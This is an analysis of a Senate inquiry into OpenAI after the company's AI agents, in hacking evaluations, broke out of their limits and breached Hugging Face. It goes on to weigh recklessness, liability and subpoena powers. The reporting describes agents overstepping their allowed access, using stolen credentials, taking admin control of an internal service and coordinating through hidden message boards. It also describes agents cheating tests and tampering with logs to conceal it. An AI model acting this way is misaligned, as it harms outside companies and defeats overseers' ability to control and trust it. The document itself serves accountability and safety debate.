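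Hugging Face also wanted more disclosure, although much of the private data was its own. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI in July to release the details of the attack so others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Delangue could not waive Hugging Face customers' privacy, but OpenAI could remove their data and still release much of the rest.

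Most of the redactions the investigators marked had little to do with security. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its training methods and the amount of computing it gives its agents from competitors, but that is a poor reason to withhold them from Congress, because a committee can receive documents in confidence. OpenAI had already shown more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to three outsiders, so it could show them to Senate investigators too.

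OpenAI would take a greater risk by sharing records with senators than with METR. It could review what METR published but would have no such control over a committee, and confidential documents sometimes leak. One solution would be to let Senate staff read the most sensitive records on OpenAI's premises without taking copies, much as METR's staff did.

Harsh treatment of OpenAI could also make other companies less willing to let outsiders in. Kahn proposes a regulator that could investigate such breaches and compel companies to hand over evidence, so that they could not avoid scrutiny by refusing to cooperate. He cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who compared the breach to a plane crash and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the investigation in this way.

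The reasons for secrecy don't apply to OpenAI's own decisions. The company could say who was told about the message board in May and why it restarted the tests in July without revealing a security flaw, a customer's data or a training method. It could identify people by their roles to protect their privacy.

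## How the letter argues that OpenAI was reckless

Hawley mainly charges that OpenAI was "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behavior, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. According to Axios, he meant that the company should have acted more drastically once its researchers knew their agents had gone rogue.

OpenAI's own account supports much of this argument. Its staff noticed agents breaking out of their limits in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and the hacking tests were running again by July 7. That was reckless in the everyday sense. The evidence for recklessness in the legal sense is weaker, because legal recklessness depends on what particular people knew, and OpenAI has disclosed little about that.

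### The warnings in May and June

The trouble began on May 12, during training and before the hacking tests, when an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on OpenAI's software-package service asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the service, so they did not have to break into anything.

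By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet by tricking the package service, which had its own connection for downloading software, into fetching outside web pages. The same day, agents using a separate, controlled route to the web found six Hugging Face users' credentials online. They used the credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small program there that relayed their web traffic.

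OpenAI has no evidence connecting that activity to the July breach. But it means agents were using other people's credentials on Hugging Face's site more than six weeks before they broke into its servers.

Around this time, an internal team noticed an agent's use of the message board and some of the internet access. OpenAI has not said whether the team also saw the use of Hugging Face credentials, or whether anyone noticed the May 12 note when it appeared. Much of the published timeline comes from the company's later investigation, so it covers far more than staff knew in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is too broad in stating that the company "knew in late May", since one team knew part of what had happened.

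The next warning reached OpenAI's security staff. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used a flaw in the package service to turn their ordinary login into an administrator's. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, an automated search for ways to connect to other machines on a network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

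That advice is the best evidence for Hawley's charge of recklessness. The staff had linked the behavior to a particular test, so they knew what to switch off, and a pause would probably have caused little disruption. At least one of the agents involved ran on IM1, which OpenAI never intended to release, so no product launch depended on how it scored.

Instead, the agents had another week. They installed scripts that let them run their own commands on the package service, and they shared credentials and techniques on the message board. Late on July 4, their heavy use of the package service knocked it offline.

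### The July 5 alert and the restart

OpenAI took the second alert more seriously. On July 5, its responders found an unauthorized user account, the agents' scripts and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package service. The company took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials.

By July 6, OpenAI had a rebuilt version running. It had removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and restricted the requests the agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild wiped the message board, though OpenAI describes this as a side effect.

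The hacking tests resumed on July 7, according to the technical report. The Next Web gives July 8, perhaps because OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuilt service under that date.

Rep. Greg Casar wrote in his September 2 letter that after both alerts "evaluations were allowed to continue". This is accurate for June 27 but incomplete for July 5, because OpenAI made substantial repairs before it resumed the tests.

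OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had some reason to, since three attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed. But just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page. By that afternoon, agents were using folder names as a new message board because they could no longer leave notes in files.

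The repairs closed particular routes but did not change the models that had found them. IM1 trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access were available, so it had a chance to learn how useful they were. OpenAI then gave IM1 the kind of unsolved tasks that drove agents to cheat.

OpenAI could have restarted more cautiously, with its monitoring of agents' written reasoning turned on. It could also have started with a small run instead of tens of thousands of agents to see whether they behaved differently, as it did when it later resumed training.

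### OpenAI's explanation and its reply to Hawley

OpenAI says that when the tests resumed, it did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. It also says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board.

This is plausible, because a security team that finds a compromised server will naturally look for the flaw and fix it, and may not ask why the software under test tried to break in. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' misbehavior does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and is writing a procedure for such cases.

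But the explanation omits that the on-call staff had identified the message board on June 27, eight days before the leaders failed to recognize it. Axios also reported that the investigation of the outage showed that agents had compromised the package service. So even without knowing about the message board, OpenAI had evidence that agents in a test had taken control of one of its internal systems, which was reason enough to keep the tests off until someone had worked out why.

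OpenAI partly concedes the point in its blog post, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report uses "could have" instead, which means only that an earlier response was possible.

The press was harsher. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, relying on earlier Reuters reporting, concluded that it had apparently ignored them. "Ignored" is too strong, since staff investigated both alerts and acted on one. According to Kahn, many commentators asked, as Hawley did, why OpenAI did not shut down the hacking tests and pause training when it discovered the message board.

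Hawley aimed his criticism at OpenAI's leadership, but there is little public evidence about what its senior executives knew before the breach. OpenAI describes only an internal team, the staff on call and the leaders responsible for incident response as knowing something beforehand. It mentions regular reports to its executives only for the period after it had established the scope of the breach. It has not said whether Altman or any other senior executive heard about the earlier warnings.

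OpenAI's reply to Hawley did not address the charge of recklessness. In a statement to Kapko, a spokesperson called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and a warning to the whole industry. The spokesperson said OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on its findings and how it was strengthening its practices.

The Associated Press received much the same statement from OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Evans was responding to both Hawley and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who had asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. The statement was general enough to serve as a reply to both letters, but it did not explain why the company had resumed the tests.

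### What "reckless" means

In everyday speech, people are reckless if they take a serious risk without enough care. The word fits the June 27 advice. It also fits the July 7 restart, but less well, because OpenAI had tried to fix the problem first.

Lawyers use "reckless" more narrowly. Under the Model Penal Code, on which many US states have based parts of their criminal law, people are reckless only if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The standard in civil cases can be easier to meet. It may be enough that someone knew facts that made the danger obvious and still didn't take a precaution that was easy compared with the harm it could prevent.

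Hawley accused OpenAI of recklessness, which is a more serious fault than the "potential negligence" that House Democrats wrote of in the August letter published by Representative Casar's office. A person can be negligent without knowing of the danger, by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken.

The case for negligence is strong. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a developer's failure to follow the industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. OpenAI could answer that tests of this kind are too new to have settled standards, and that Anthropic and Meta have also reported breaches by their agents. But OpenAI didn't use on these tests a monitoring system that it used on other work, and it has admitted that it should have responded sooner.

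The best evidence of recklessness is again the advice of June 27. The staff on call knew that agents were probing the network and using the package service to move through it, and they could have stopped the test. OpenAI's best defense is that the danger the staff could see was to OpenAI's own systems. The company has not said that they knew agents had reached the internet, and without that knowledge they might not have expected harm to another company.

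The team that saw the internet access in May had more reason to worry about outsiders, but OpenAI has not said whether that team and the on-call staff compared what they knew. Courts disagree about whether to treat a company as knowing what its employees collectively know when no single employee saw the whole danger. OpenAI might therefore be in a better legal position if its teams did not talk to each other, even though poor communication was part of the problem.

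The restart looks more like negligence than recklessness. A company that shuts down a compromised service, repairs it and reports the flaw is taking the risk seriously, even if the repair turns out to be inadequate. That judgment would change if the person who approved the restart knew that agents had also been reaching the internet and working together. Hawley has asked for internal communications, and those from July 5 to 7 would probably show whether that person knew.

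### The researchers' warnings

Hawley also connected the breach with the danger that AI could kill all human beings. "Just this week," he wrote, three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

The press accounts confirm this for only one of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. Kapko reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% and said that guardrails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, are lacking.

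Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. In a widely shared post, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His warning describes what others believe and gives an earlier date than Hubinger's. The accounts of the post include no percentage from Coxon.

The third researcher remains unidentified. Axios quotes Hawley's claim without naming anyone, Kapko names only Coxon and Hubinger, and Reuters counted two researchers whose warnings had spread widely that week. Hawley may have seen a post the reporters did not mention. But if Coxon did not give a figure, Hawley would have needed two researchers besides Hubinger to reach three.

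The figure is also weak support for the charge against OpenAI, because it is one specialist's judgment about the future of AI, which the events of July can neither confirm nor refute. Those events do show that agents can abandon their task, organize themselves and break into a company's live systems without any human telling them to. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models are capable enough to make loss of control possible. Hawley could have made his point about the danger by citing that admission alone.

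Hawley also asked what might happen if agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities. The question is fair, because an agent with a different task from the July agents might break into a bank or a utility to get something it needed. Attacking a power company would not have helped the July agents pass their test.

Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, also wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to ABC News. If OpenAI restarted its tests quickly because of competition, Hawley's charge of recklessness would be stronger, since commercial hurry is a poor justification for putting other companies at risk. OpenAI has not said whether its schedule affected the decision.

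### Who is liable when AI goes rogue

Hawley asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" US law has no settled answer, and the outcome would depend on the kind of case.

A criminal hacking case against OpenAI would be difficult. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear, and that the crime is knowingly hacking a website. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers reckless damage only if the person who caused it intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. So proof that OpenAI ran its tests recklessly would not be enough.

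The agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized. If employees had written those notes, a prosecutor could try to hold the company responsible for what those employees knew. It is unclear whether a court would treat an AI model's reasoning the same way. Slabe (2026) cites this breach as an example in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

A civil suit would be simpler. Hugging Face could claim that OpenAI's negligence had forced it to investigate the attack, replace its credentials and repair its systems. It would have to prove that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about who knew what. A court could order OpenAI to produce some of that evidence, but Hugging Face would first have to sue OpenAI, which is one of its customers.

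Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. Courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes the same rule for advanced AI. Under that rule, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face for the damage no matter how careful it had been.

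The breach is mixed evidence for this proposal. OpenAI has listed several precautions it did not take, including monitoring it says would have caught the agents in time. Reasonable care might therefore have been enough to prevent the breach, which suggests negligence law could deal with a case like this. But strict liability would spare a victim the hardest part of the case, finding out what happened inside the company. Its main drawback is that a developer might run fewer tests for dangerous abilities, though Congress could limit the rule to tests that harm outsiders.

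Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before anyone is harmed. The strength of that incentive depends on how much they would have to pay. The agents took a limited amount of data from Hugging Face, so damages for this breach alone might not worry a company as large as OpenAI, but a similar attack on a hospital or a bank could cost far more.

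Hawley has long favored letting people sue over harm from AI. At a May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman testified, he asked, "Why don't we just make you liable in court?", according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). He suggested that Congress could create a federal right for individuals to bring such suits.

In autumn 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law over harm the systems cause. Reason (2025) reported that the bill's definition of harm includes psychological anguish and emotional distress. It discussed the bill alongside two lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after forming intimate "relationships" with chatbots.

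The bill fits those cases much better than the breach. Product liability normally applies to things a company has sold or supplied to others. IM1 did most of the damage to Hugging Face, and OpenAI never released it as a product. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents in the breach ran on a version that had reduced safeguards and was not for sale. A court might therefore decide that no product had caused the harm.

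In the same week, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for federal evaluation of advanced AI systems. It comes closer to addressing the problem because it would assess a model's capabilities before anyone is hurt. But it centers on systems that a company intends to release, so it would again leave out IM1. To cover a breach like this one, Congress would need rules for models that companies build and test only for their own use.

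## The sixteen questions and the documents requested

Kapko's article attaches Hawley's letter, but the press accounts give the subjects of the 16 questions without their wording. A reader of those accounts can judge how well the public record covers each subject, but not whether it answers a particular question.

According to Axios, the questions concern the breach and OpenAI's response, and the document requests also cover its internal policies and procedures. The Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle also mentions requests for records of how OpenAI handled rogue AI activity. Kapko lists internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions.

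The public record is strongest on what the agents did and weakest on what people at OpenAI knew and decided.

| Subject | Answered publicly? | Main gaps | Records that could fill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach | Mostly | Why many agents stopped at once on July 12; the wording of their instructions | Logs of when test runs started and ended; the instructions |
| Technical details | Partly | How IM1's training differed from that of models OpenAI sells | IM1's training records |
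| OpenAI's response | Partly | What results would justify starting the largest training run | Criteria for resuming; tests of the new safeguards |
| Leaders' reasoning | Partly | Who approved the July restart and what they knew | Approvals, meeting notes and messages |
| Internal communications | No | What staff told one another about the warnings | Emails, chat messages and incident reports |
| Policies and procedures | Partly | What staff had to do about an alert before the breach | The versions in force from May to July |
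| Other rogue AI activity | Partly | How many incidents there were | Monitoring alerts, including those that staff dismissed |

### What the documents could add

Hawley would probably learn the most from the internal communications. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agents' messages but only summaries of what its staff knew. Staff messages from May to July would show what people understood at the time, without the hindsight that will shape any answers OpenAI writes now.

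Hawley needs the old versions of the policies, because the revisions OpenAI is now writing would show only what it plans to do next time. The old versions could show whether the staff on call on June 27 followed procedure when they advised that the test could continue. If they did, the procedure itself was at fault.

Hawley also wrote that Americans deserve the details of "other incidents of AI models going rogue" besides the July breach, according to ABC News. OpenAI has disclosed several such incidents, but Reuters reported that the company's agents had used more than 10 websites besides the German one for unauthorized communication.

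A list compiled by OpenAI would depend on what the company counts as an incident and might leave out misbehavior that does not fit its usual categories. The underlying alerts would be a better check, though Hawley's staff would have far more to read.

The technical evidence presents the same problem. The outside investigators had so much material that they needed AI agents to help read it. Hawley's staff would need similar help or have to request records on particular points, such as the simultaneous stop on July 12.

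### An example: who approved the restart

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's timeline leaves unclear who authorized the restart of the hacking tests in July and whom, if anyone, staff told about what they had seen in late May. The outlet does not attribute either question to Hawley, but both are relevant to the decisions he is investigating.

Neither question can be answered from the public record, but several ordinary records could show who restarted the tests. The file on the July 5 incident may show who closed the incident and on what conditions. The system that launches tests may have recorded which account started the new runs, and messages from July 5 to 7 could show what the people involved discussed.

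These records might also show that nobody formally approved the restart. Researchers may have gone back to work once the package service was running again. In that case, Hawley would want to know whether OpenAI's rules required approval after such an incident.

To trace the May observation, Hawley would need the messages of the team that made it and any report it filed. Records from July alone would probably not be enough. If OpenAI finds no report, it should say so, because the lack of one would suggest that the warning never left the team.

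Hawley's charge of recklessness would be much stronger if the two answers showed that the person who approved the restart had also received the May warning. A reply that "the relevant teams" had reviewed the repairs would not show whether that was so.

### Which demands were new

House Democrats had already asked for much of what Hawley wants. Their August letter, published by Representative Casar's office, requested a timeline, technical evidence, information about safeguards and a count of other incidents. OpenAI could reuse much of the material it gave them, but Casar had found that response insufficient.

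Hawley's request for internal communications goes further than the earlier congressional letters. Casar and his colleagues asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI of the risk, a question the company could answer in its own words. Hawley asked for the messages themselves, which would let him check such an answer.

State officials had come closer to this. The letter that the Iowa Attorney General published told OpenAI to preserve complaints and recommendations about extra safeguards, but did not request them. Alabama's subpoena demanded the names of employees who had raised safety concerns. Blumenthal, writing the same day as Hawley, asked when OpenAI had informed its safety committee, which also bears on what the company's leadership knew.

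Hawley's broadest subject is the danger that AI could pose to humanity. His office announced an investigation into OpenAI "for Hacking, Existential Risk of AI Products". The press accounts do not say which questions or document requests, if any, deal with that danger. Records of the July breach could not establish how likely AI is to kill everyone, but OpenAI's internal risk assessments could show how likely its staff think it is and whether that view affected their decisions about testing.

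## What the October 1 deadline could compel

Hawley's letter was a voluntary request, and OpenAI would have broken no law by missing the October 1 deadline or refusing to reply. News reports made the letter sound like an order. Axios wrote that Hawley was "demanding" answers, and Reuters, in a report carried by Deccan Chronicle, wrote that he "directed" OpenAI to provide them by the deadline.

Hawley would need a subpoena to compel an answer. He could issue one in about a week, but enforcing it against a company determined to resist would probably take until well into 2027. His leverage therefore came mostly from the trouble and bad publicity a subpoena would cause.

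Committees usually ask for information before they issue a subpoena, because asking is quicker. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes informal contacts and voluntary requests as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Any senator can send a voluntary request on any subject, but a subpoena must come from a committee or subcommittee, concern a matter within its jurisdiction and serve a legislative purpose. Hawley could easily show a legislative purpose, since he had just introduced a bill on evaluating advanced AI.

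### Whether the breach is within the subcommittee's jurisdiction

Hawley's subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so a hacking investigation is an odd fit for it. The parent Senate committee's *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025) name the subcommittees but don't define what each one covers.

The best basis for the investigation is a Senate resolution printed with those rules. It lets the committee, or "any duly authorized subcommittee", investigate crime that affects national health, welfare and safety, and it lists "computer fraud" as an example. It also covers the records of any corporation.

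OpenAI could still object that the subject is outside this subcommittee's authority. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of a contempt conviction on similar grounds. The defendant's organization sold political books, and the committee that questioned him had authority to investigate lobbying, which the Court took to mean direct approaches to Congress. But the Court read that authority narrowly partly to avoid a conflict with free speech, and a request for security records raises that concern much less.

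Judges generally ask only whether an inquiry can fairly be considered part of a committee's work, so the objection would probably fail against a demand for records of the breach. It would be stronger against one for OpenAI's internal views on human extinction, which have little to do with computer crime. Hawley could answer that preventing a catastrophe is part of disaster management.

### How Hawley could issue a subpoena

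The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management* (2025) set out the steps:

1. Hawley notifies the subcommittee's ranking minority member, its senior Democrat. He can go ahead if that senator approves or does not object within two days, not counting weekends and some holidays.
2. If the senator objects, Hawley needs a vote of the subcommittee's members.
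3. Hawley notifies the chairman and the senior Democrat of the full committee and waits another two days, not counting weekends. They can waive the wait, and he can skip it by certifying in writing that the subpoena is urgent. Neither of them has a veto.
4. Hawley, or another member he chooses, signs the subpoena.

Hawley's subcommittee can issue subpoenas itself, so The Next Web understated his position when it described him as having "subpoena-adjacent machinery". If he had started the process on October 2, the day after the deadline, he could have issued a subpoena by about October 9 without any Democrat's active support. He could also have started before the deadline.

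Democrats also had little reason to object. Blumenthal, who sits on the full committee, had sent Altman a critical letter the same day Hawley did.

The subcommittee's rules refer to producing records "at a hearing", while the full committee's rule on documents has no such limit, so OpenAI could argue that Hawley had to schedule a hearing first. In the 1960s, the Supreme Court overturned two contempt convictions because committees had not followed their own rules. Hawley could avoid the problem by making the documents due at a hearing.

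Hawley would need a hearing to question OpenAI's employees under oath, unless the full committee helped. The full committee's staff can take depositions, which are sworn interviews held in private, but the subcommittee's staff cannot. Hawley could hold the hearing alone, because one senator is enough to take sworn testimony.

A subpoena from the full committee would avoid both the jurisdiction question and the problem with the hearing rule, but Hawley would have to persuade Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, to issue one. Paul can do so after giving the committee's senior Democrat 72 hours' notice, and does not need that senator's consent. Most Senate committees let the chairman issue a subpoena only with the senior minority member's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026).

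### How the Senate enforces a subpoena

A company generally cannot sue to block a congressional subpoena. To contest one, it has to refuse to comply and then defend the refusal when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. The Senate can respond to a refusal with a criminal referral, a civil suit or its own power to detain people.

Willfully defying a subpoena is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine and up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal to the Senate, which by custom votes on whether to send the case to a federal prosecutor. The law requires the prosecutor to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to do so. Even a conviction might not get Hawley the documents, because the court would be punishing the refusal rather than enforcing the subpoena.

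A civil suit is a better way to get documents. The full committee would first have to approve a resolution, and the Senate would then vote to direct its lawyers to sue. If a federal judge ordered OpenAI to comply and it still refused, the judge could impose penalties until it gave in.

The best precedent comes from another subcommittee of the same committee. In October 2015, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-ad site Backpage, for documents about how the company screened ads for sex trafficking. When Ferrer did not fully comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to sue him, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. At the same pace, a subpoena issued to OpenAI in October 2026 would lead to a court order in August 2027.

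The Senate could also detain someone until they complied, a power known as inherent contempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* notes that Congress still has this power, subject to practical limits. The Senate last used it in the 1930s and is very unlikely to use it again for a dispute over company emails.

### What binds a company that answers voluntarily

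OpenAI did not have to answer Hawley, but it could not lawfully lie to him. Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a congressional investigation is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the speaker is not under oath. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* explains that a 1996 amendment restored the department's ability to prosecute such cases, and that the law covers investigations under the authority of a committee or subcommittee.

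Prosecutors do use the law against making false statements to Congress. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to making such statements in a letter to two committees.

OpenAI's August report shows that a team at the company saw the message board in May. An employee who knew this and told Hawley in OpenAI's reply that nobody at the company had seen it before July would risk prosecution. The company could lawfully decline to name the team, because courts have generally not treated silence as criminal concealment unless the person had a legal duty to disclose.

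The false-statements law probably covers OpenAI's answers to Hawley, who wrote as a subcommittee chairman opening an investigation. It may not cover the company's answers to Casar and his fellow House Democrats, because they wrote without a committee's authority. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that Hawley's subcommittee itself never authorized an investigation, but relying on that argument would be a serious risk.

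A separate law punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs a congressional inquiry, also with up to five years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies, and committees* (2024). "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, which can include hiding or destroying documents. OpenAI could therefore openly refuse to give Hawley its staff's messages, but an employee who deleted them to keep them from him could face prosecution. The law mentions committees but not subcommittees. A court would probably still treat a subcommittee's inquiry as part of its parent committee's work.

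### What OpenAI could decline to give

OpenAI could withhold anything from a voluntary reply, but under a subpoena it would need a legal reason to withhold information, and several of the usual reasons are weak.

Trade secrecy is a common objection, but Louis Fisher, a scholar of Congress's powers, writes that legislative needs can override it. Employees could invoke the Fifth Amendment to avoid incriminating themselves, but a company has no such right.

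The law on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, is less settled. Bopp and Lay (2013) write that committees may respect the privilege but do not have to. However, in a 2020 case over a subpoena for Trump's financial records, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people who receive congressional subpoenas have "long been understood" to keep the privilege. *House Rules* (2022) calls this statement surprising, because Trump had not relied on the privilege and the Court had never let it override Congress's power to set its own procedures.

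OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings. If lawyers are running that review, the company could claim that the review's findings are privileged. Privilege would not normally cover the messages employees sent one another in May and July, which are the records Hawley most needs.

OpenAI also had a reason to prefer a subpoena for any privileged material it was willing to share. A company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to Congress may lose the right to withhold them in other cases, and OpenAI was already facing Alabama's investigation. For this reason, companies sometimes ask a committee for a "friendly" subpoena.

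### How OpenAI could supply confidential material

OpenAI and Hawley's staff could negotiate over sensitive records. *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists common compromises, including a narrower set of documents, written answers instead of documents, and private review of trade secrets by the committee. In his September 2025 request to OpenAI about chatbots, Hawley offered to let the company discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff.

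OpenAI would be wise to get a written confidentiality agreement before handing anything over. The committee can vote to close a hearing to protect trade secrets, but only if either a law requires secrecy, or the government obtained the information in confidence and releasing it would unfairly harm the company's competitive position. A written agreement would help show that OpenAI supplied its records in confidence.

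Senators who leak confidential business risk expulsion under Senate rules, and staff risk dismissal. The public cannot obtain the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to Congress. But the Constitution protects senators from lawsuits over what they say in Senate proceedings. If Hawley read an OpenAI document aloud at a hearing, the company could not sue him, even if he had promised to keep it secret. OpenAI should therefore remove working credentials and attack tools from any copies it provides.

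### Hawley's 2025 demands to Meta and OpenAI

The Next Web wrote that congressional letters "frequently produce documents that answer nothing". The obvious test is what came of the similar requests Hawley sent to Meta and OpenAI a year earlier.

In August 2025, as chairman of a Judiciary subcommittee, Hawley opened an investigation into reports that Meta's chatbots had held "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children. He asked for the company's chatbot policies and communications by September 19. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to testify at a hearing that week, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025).

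On September 18, Hawley expanded the investigation to OpenAI, Google, Snap and Character.AI, and sent Meta a further request. His office published the text, which asked for all the documents by October 17. OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

Little is publicly known about what Meta or OpenAI then handed over, so it is unclear from the 2025 requests whether Hawley's letters get results. Any documents may have gone to his staff in confidence. But the public learned little from the companies' replies, which matters here because Hawley says Americans deserve the details.

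Hawley did not seem to expect much from voluntary cooperation. At the hearing, he said that AI companies would not change until they had to face juries. In late October 2025, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. He may have valued the requests more as support for legislation than as a way to get documents.

OpenAI's reply to House Democrats about the same breach is a better test of The Next Web's claim. The reply relied heavily on published material, which is close to what The Next Web predicted. But unlike those Democrats, Hawley could threaten a subpoena.

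The Supreme Court observed in 1927 that "mere requests" for information often fail, but the Congressional Research Service writes that people comply with many voluntary requests at least in part. Some of that cooperation comes from federal agencies, which, unlike OpenAI, depend on Congress for their budgets. According to The Next Web, however, OpenAI was asking Congress for national AI safety rules on the day of Hawley's letter. That gave it a reason to cooperate with a senator.

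### What happens when this Congress ends

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Hawley's inquiry can continue after that because the Senate, with only about a third of its seats up for election every two years, treats itself as a continuing body. The committee's current authority to investigate runs until February 28, 2027.

A subpoena could also remain in force after this Congress ends. In 2025, the Senate kept the committee's subpoenas from the previous Congress in force, and it could do so again. If the Senate had already sued OpenAI, the case could continue as long as the Senate or the subcommittee told the court it still wanted the material.

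Hawley won a six-year term in 2024, so he was not on the ballot in November 2026. The elections affect his chairmanship only through control of the Senate, because the majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee. If Republicans keep the majority, he could remain chairman, though the party may reassign its members in January. If Democrats win it, he would lose the chairmanship and the power to start a subpoena.

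Blumenthal has shown at least as much interest in OpenAI's records as Hawley has, but a Democratic chairman would have to choose to continue the investigation. OpenAI therefore has a reason to delay if it expects Democrats to take control, and a reason to settle with Hawley if it expects him to remain chairman.

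## What happened after the letter

There is no known public record of OpenAI answering Hawley's 16 questions by the October 1 deadline, or by early December 2026. The company may have answered privately, because replies to Congress often go to a committee's staff in private and neither side has to announce them. There is also no known record of Hawley extending the deadline, publishing documents from OpenAI or issuing a subpoena.

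Hawley held a hearing on September 30, which Altman declined to attend. California went further, subpoenaing OpenAI at the end of September and suing it in November. Two other senators and a group of House Democrats also made demands, but compliance was voluntary, as it was with Hawley's letter.

### The hearing without Altman

Hawley's subcommittee met the day before the deadline to discuss "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley said he had invited Altman, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation arrived the Friday before, September 25.

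The notice was short for a chief executive. The subcommittee's ordinary subpoena procedure takes about a week, so Hawley could not easily have forced Altman to come on that date. He could have subpoenaed Altman for a second hearing, but there is no known record that he tried.

Hawley held his hearing before OpenAI's documents were due, although investigators usually collect documents before questioning witnesses so they can check the answers. He had announced plans on September 29 for a bill on liability for AI hacking, and he used the hearing to argue for it. The timing suggests he wanted the hearing more to build support for legislation than to establish what OpenAI had done.

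In its response to the invitation, OpenAI also focused on legislation. The spokesperson said the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties and looked forward to working with Hawley on a federal safety law, but did not mention his 16 questions in the statement. Lawmakers may have learned something in those meetings, but they are a poor substitute for the internal messages Hawley had requested.

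### What the witnesses added

Five witnesses testified under oath, none of whom worked at OpenAI at the time of the breach. Chris Painter, president of METR, was the best informed about it. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter mostly repeated figures that METR had published in August, including a count of roughly 700 agents that joined the attack.

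Painter also described the attack on Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. This fits the outside investigators' finding that the agents broke in to learn how to fool the scorer. An inquiry limited to the break-in would therefore miss much of the misbehavior.

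Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. He recommended that the law require evaluations during a model's development and internal use. Such a rule could have covered IM1, which OpenAI never intended to release.

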